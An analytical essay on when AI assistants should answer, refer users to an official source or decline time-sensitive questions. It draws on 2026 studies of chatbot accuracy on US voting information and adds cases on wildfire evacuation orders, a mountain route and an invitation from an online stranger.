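An assistant checks on Thursday and finds that the organiser of the Riverside night market has posted no cancellation. By Saturday afternoon the wind has picked up, and the user asks, "Is the market still on tonight?" The organiser may decide within the hour whether to cancel, so if the assistant relies on Thursday's check, it could send the user to an empty pier.

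| Form | What the user might see | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with event cancellations." | The user doesn't learn whom to ask |
| Referral without an answer | "I can't tell whether tonight's market is on. The organiser posts cancellations on this page." | The user learns nothing more unless they open the page |
| Answer with a referral | "The organiser had posted no cancellation on Thursday afternoon. Check this page before you leave." | The user may rely on the answer and skip the page |
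| Banner | Any reply from the model, next to a box in which the app links to the organiser's notices | The reply may be wrong, and the user may ignore the box |
| Official data in the answer | "The organiser cancelled tonight's market at 16:02 because of high winds." | The organiser's data may be late, or the model may misreport it |

The app's ordinary software adds a banner when a question seems to be about a particular topic, so the banner doesn't depend on what the model writes. Official data goes through the model, but it can give the user a current answer without a click.

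### From refusing to answering

The best evidence on these choices comes from American elections. Voters ask chatbots when and where to vote. A state or county office sets those dates and places, and several groups tested the chatbots' answers before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

In early 2024, developers mostly promised referrals. OpenAI announced in January that ChatGPT would direct some procedural questions to CanIVote.org, and Anthropic announced in February that Claude would direct voting questions to TurboVote, another voter information service. For Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, reporters put six queries to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. ChatGPT never mentioned CanIVote.org and Claude never mentioned TurboVote, although neither company had said exactly when the referrals would begin. Around the 2024 election,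 Microsoft Copilot and OpenAI's new search service declined election questions and referred users elsewhere, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Voter's Helper*.

By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to "open up" to questions about the midterms, as Nix (2026) put it in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*.

Estimates of how many people ask such questions vary widely. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. The wording may explain much of the gap, since some people who read an AI summary above their search results wouldn't call that using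 a chatbot. Jonathan Nagler of New York University studied records of chatbot conversations and found that users asked factual questions, such as when the election is, much more often than they asked whom to vote for.

### How often the answers are wrong

Answers about voting became more accurate between two rounds of tests in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Researchers at this American organisation asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries common questions. In September and October 2025, they collected 497 responses about how to register and when the primary and general elections were in six states. Google AI made a factual error in 6.9% of its responses and ChatGPT in 8.2%. In January and February 2026, the researchers collected another 402 responses from three states and found no errors.

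The improvement is probably real, but the two rounds aren't directly comparable. The second covered fewer states and more kinds of question, including polling places and postal voting. During that round, Google also began to replace its summaries with bare lists of links, which make no factual claims and so can't contain a factual error. The published percentages imply that about 160 of the 402 responses were such lists. If the other 240 or so were independent of one another, finding no errors among them would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%. (When a sample of n answers contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.)

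A study from October 2026 found much less favourable results. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarises research that her group, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned on seven AI products and 63 closely contested races. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

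A third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products contributed equally to the sample, about 7% of the answers from the other four must have been wrong or out of date.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found a similar share of wrong answers. They work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states. Of the English answers, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were out of date and another 6% were wrong in some other way, which rounds to 29% in total. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and between 61% and 66% for the other four.

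de la Fuente and colleagues put the share of answers that could seriously mislead a voter at 12%, which counts only the outdated and inaccurate ones. That seems too low by their own definitions. They classed an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but someone who followed it could still miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away.

Even a small mistake in an outdated answer can matter. Arizona lets voters fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot for a limited time after Election Day. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days, but a temporary law had changed it to five calendar days for the 2026 elections. Election Day is Tuesday 3 November, so the old deadline would have been Tuesday 10 November, but the new one is Sunday 8 November. A voter who believed those models could have tried to fix their signature two days too late.

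### Why the studies disagree

States United found no errors, while Gardner reports errors in about one answer in seven. Both can be right.

The choice of products explains part of the difference, because States United didn't test Claude or Copilot, the two that did worst in Gardner's study. But ChatGPT made no errors in one study and had a 10% error rate in the other. The difference in questions probably matters more. "When is the general election in Michigan?" has the same short answer for everyone in the state, whereas people who type half a question into Google may want to know about an exception or a recent change. States may also have changed their rules, and developers their products, in the months between the tests.

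The definitions explain less than one might expect. States United counted a response as inaccurate if any checkable claim in it was wrong, which is at least as strict as the standard Gardner describes.

de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so their figures describe places where a model is especially likely to be out of date. They also reached five of the six models through the interfaces that developers use, which may lack the instructions and election features of the consumer apps. They asked each question once, so small differences between models could be chance.

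The results of an audit by Kevin Greene at Princeton University fall between the extremes. According to Bode and Groome, he found that most answers about who can vote, and about the time, place and manner of voting, were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. Some models refused to answer. The figure of nearly 36% in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) is not comparable because it comes from a study of how chatbots handle news, including election news.

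Most leading assistants probably answer ordinary questions about deadlines correctly. A wrong answer is more likely when the rule is new, has exceptions or depends on where the user lives.

Schaul and Duncan tested that last condition for the Post by giving six chatbots addresses in every county in the United States and asking for a guide to each voter's ballot, which produced more than 3,000 guides. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time. When they named one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides gave the wrong district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually didn't name one.

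Some errors came from websites that were partly AI-generated. ChatGPT assigned an address in Burke County, Georgia, to the wrong district, citing a small site whose owner told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." An official lookup tool can match an address to a district exactly, so there is little reason for a model to infer the district from web pages.

### When assistants name the office

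States United also recorded how often each product mentioned the state's official election website. ChatGPT did so in 88.2% of its answers to "Where is my closest polling location?" but in 33.6% of its other answers. The first percentage seems to represent 15 of 17 answers, so it is imprecise, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

The researchers explain that the chatbots couldn't match a voter's address with a precinct map, so they had to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. ChatGPT answered other questions itself and usually didn't mention the official site. It therefore tended to refer voters when they would have noticed that its answer was incomplete, but not when it gave them a plausible deadline that might be out of date.

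Google's summaries did somewhat better, mentioning a state election site in every polling-place answer and in half of the others. Around 2 February 2026, Google replaced its summaries on election questions with lists of links, accompanied by nine words of text and no explanation. None of the responses after that change mentioned a state site.

The lists were better than that zero suggests. They had an average of 9.6 links, compared with 3.7 in the earlier summaries, and in sessions without a Google account about 1.6 of these went to state government pages. The official page was often there, but the user had to recognise it among the others, a problem that one sentence naming the state election office would have fixed.

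States United asked Google AI why the format had changed and was told about accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to earn money from. The researchers treat the last reason as an admission of commercial pressure, but a chatbot's explanation of its developer's decisions is weak evidence of the real reasons.

### What the companies did for the 2026 midterms

Anthropic relied at first on a banner and web search. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) explains that Claude's website shows the banner when users ask about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. For the midterms, the banner linked to TurboVote, run by the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works. Because the banner is separate from the reply, a voter can find TurboVote even if Claude has just given them the wrong deadline. States United recommends that other companies do the same,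 partly because a banner would remain after a change of format like Google's.

Anthropic also used more than 600 prompts to test whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. These figures don't measure accuracy. In the ISD test, Sonnet 4.6 had web search available but gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of the English questions. The two tests used different questions, but Sonnet's result is a reason not to assume that a search has verified the answer.

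By 20 October 2026, two weeks before Election Day, ChatGPT could draw on information from Democracy Works about registration, deadlines and voting locations in all languages, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Democracy Works compiles this information with state and local election officials and watches for changes. ChatGPT's answers also link to official sources, so users get a referral as well as the data. Anthropic later announced a similar partnership with Democracy Works for Claude.

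*How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes tools for polling places and registration deadlines that Google was adding to Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app. Google took its data from state and local governments and from Democracy Works.

These are sensible measures, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether they worked. States United and ISD finished testing before OpenAI's data went live. Gardner's sample comes from October, so some of its ChatGPT answers may predate the launch. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of answers to the same questions with and without the official data.

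Schaul and Duncan write that the partnerships "did not prevent significant errors", which is true of the guides they tested. But most of the errors they describe concern candidates and districts, while the data OpenAI describes covers registration, deadlines and places to vote. The Post's test therefore shows that an assistant with reliable data on polling places can still be wrong about candidates and districts, but not that the data was wrong or that ChatGPT ignored it.

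Anthropic told the Post that it had tested its models and strengthened their safeguards, and OpenAI said that it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT clearly shows its sources. Amazon went further. After finding the cause of the errors, it paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides, judging it better to provide no guide than a wrong one.

The effect of the banners is also unknown. A study that grades only the text of an answer does not count the banner, even if many voters click it. To measure the benefit, a company would need to report how many people opened the link and whether it changed what they did.

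### The argument for declining

Gardner's position is that if AI systems can't get simple facts right, "they should not be in the business of providing them." That is too broad, since it would also rule out the large majority of answers that were correct. A narrower argument applies to details that meet three conditions:

1. The answer depends on something the assistant may not know, such as the user's exact address.
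2. It can change late, after the pages that the assistant reads were written.
3. A particular office sets it and has to correct it when it changes.

An assistant should decline and send the user to the responsible office when a general web page may be wrong for that user, a correct answer may soon be out of date, and the office is a better source. States United points out that the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first. The harm from an error also matters, because a voter who arrives a day late can't vote in that election.

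| Question | Depends on the user's address? | Can change late? | Sensible response without live official data |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is Election Day? | No | Hardly ever | Answer |
| When is my state's primary? | Only on the state | Sometimes | Check the state's site, then answer with a link |
| Where is my polling place? | Yes | Yes | Refer to the official lookup tool |
| Is the night market still on? | No | Yes | Refer to the organiser's notices |

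Every question in the table has an office or organiser responsible for the answer, so having one isn't enough reason to decline. Refusing to give the date of Election Day, for example, would only annoy people. Meta's model, Muse Spark, wrongly gave it as 4 November in two of ISD's tests, but the remedy is for the app to supply the date.

State primaries need more care. Arizona moved its 2026 primary from 4 August to 21 July early in the year, and Muse Spark still gave the August date. A voter who relied on it would have been two weeks late. But the date is the same for everyone in Arizona and the state publishes it, so an assistant that opens the state's page can answer.

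### What happens if nobody follows the link

The main objection to declining is that a referral helps only the people who use it. Jevin West of the University of Washington told the Post that voters should check official sources, "but that's not where consumers are going". He doubts that disclaimers achieve much, for reasons similar to why many users ignore hedges. But he thinks a separate link to a trusted partner is a step in the right direction.

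Some arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that 5.9% of an assistant's answers would mislead a voter, as in Gardner's sample, and that 20% of users open the official link and discover any mistake. (The 20% is invented.) Out of 1,000 users, the number who remain misled is

1,000 × 0.059 × 0.8 ≈ 47.

If the assistant gives only the link, nobody is misled, but some users will give up. If more than 47 do, giving an answer along with the link is better, provided that having no answer is as harmful as having a wrong one. It is probably less harmful, since people without an answer know they still need one and may ask a neighbour. If 22% of the answers are wrong, as they were when the Post's chatbots named a district, 176 users remain misled and the case for giving only the link is much stronger.

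An assistant should decline more readily when it often gets that kind of question wrong, not merely because the topic is voting. Too many partial answers can also discourage people from voting. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) warns that many small mistakes and contradictions could make voting seem so complicated that people give up.

Declining also affects some groups more than others. Gardner reports that 32% of responses to Spanish voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A referral may not help Spanish-speaking voters much, because only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. Answering in Spanish doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the ISD test, 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of English ones, mostly because the Spanish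 answers left more out. An assistant could translate the relevant lines of the official page, link to it, and say which language it is in.

Official sites can also be out of date. De la Fuente and colleagues urge election officials to look for stale pages and documents from earlier elections, since chatbots read these too. An assistant should link to the page or lookup tool with the answer, because a user sent to a state's home page still has to search for it.

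### Does live official data remove the need?

If an assistant has the user's address and can query the election office's current records, it no longer has to guess and has little reason to withhold a polling place. Users get the answer at once, including those who would never have opened a link. OpenAI and Google were right to move in this direction, though nobody has yet measured the results.

The assistant still needs to give a link and the time of the last update. Democracy Works is careful, but the election office remains the responsible source. A late change has to reach Democracy Works before it can reach ChatGPT. The model can also leave out part of a correct record. When ISD asked directly about the four identification digits that Utah requires on postal ballots, 10 of 12 answers explained that officials could verify the voter's signature if the digits were missing. Of 36 answers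 to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check.

Few other details have data as good as election data. De la Fuente and colleagues note that elections get unusual attention from officials, charities and journalists, while less visible public services don't. The organiser of the Riverside market may have only a web page and a phone number. If the page won't load on Saturday afternoon, the assistant should say that it can't tell whether the market is on and give the organiser's number.

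### Evacuation orders

The office that seems responsible for a decision may not be the one that makes it. Cal Fire, California's forestry and fire protection department, coordinates the state's wildfire response, but law enforcement issues evacuation orders. An assistant should therefore not send someone to Cal Fire to ask whether they must leave.

Cal Fire's chatbot couldn't provide information about evacuation orders or reliably identify who issues them, according to CalMatters' *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot*. The chatbot draws on the department's website and a related site about preparing for fires. When reporters asked who issues the orders, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes said it didn't know.

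The chatbot also described the Ranch Fire as 50% contained, citing a "latest" update that was six days old, when the true figure was 85%. Small changes in wording affected its answers too. A question about an "evacuation kit" produced a list of supplies, but questions about a "go bag" or a "wildfire ready kit" did not, although the information was on the site that the chatbot used.

Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, Issac Sanchez, told CalMatters that if there were no evacuation orders for a fire, the chatbot should say that there didn't appear to be any evacuations. That answer is safe only if the chatbot has access to every current order. If it reads only Cal Fire's pages, it may miss an order that the sheriff issued ten minutes ago and Cal Fire hasn't yet posted. Like Grok's false all-clear during the 2025 tsunami warning, the chatbot's answer could then leave a user in danger.

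An assistant without a live feed of evacuation orders should say that it can't confirm whether one is in force, and link to the local emergency alerts. If the user can see flames or smoke close by, the assistant should also tell them to leave without waiting for an official order if they can do so safely, and to call the emergency services if they can't.

### A remote mountain route

Suppose a user asks whether a remote ridge will be safe to climb on Sunday. The answer depends on the snow, the weather and the group's abilities, and it may change within a few hours.

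The ranger station is the right place to ask about the route, as the sheriff's office advised after the Mount Shasta rescue, but the rangers can't guarantee that it is safe. They may not have seen the upper part that week, and the weather may change. The assistant should decline to call the route safe and instead help the user ask whether there is snow on the ridge, when climbers should turn back, and whether the group has enough experience. It can still give general advice about food, water and equipment.

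When a user asks about a mountain trip, the assistant has to refer them to the ranger station while they are still planning. They can't open a link once they lose phone signal, and the station may be closed if they set out at three in the morning. If someone asks from the mountain because they are lost or hurt, the assistant should tell them to contact the emergency services first.

### An invitation from an unknown contact

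Suppose someone the user has met only online invites them to a bar on Friday at eight, and the user asks the assistant whether the details are right. As with Meta's chatbot persona, checking the bar's address and hours won't show whether anyone will be there to meet them.

When a user plans to meet a stranger, the assistant can't refer them to a responsible office, because no office is responsible for the stranger's intentions. Nor should the assistant ask the stranger to vouch for themselves, because a dishonest one would say yes. If the assistant replies, "Yes, the bar is at that address and opens at six," the user may take this as confirmation of the meeting.

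A better reply would be: "The bar exists and is open on Friday evening, but I can't confirm who invited you or whether they'll be there." The assistant could suggest a video call first, though video can be faked. It could also advise the user to tell a friend where they are going and arrange their own way home. If the contact has asked for money, wants to meet somewhere private or has told the user to keep the meeting secret, the assistant should advise against going. If the contact is a character the assistant itself is playing, it should say that it is an AI and that there is nobody to meet.
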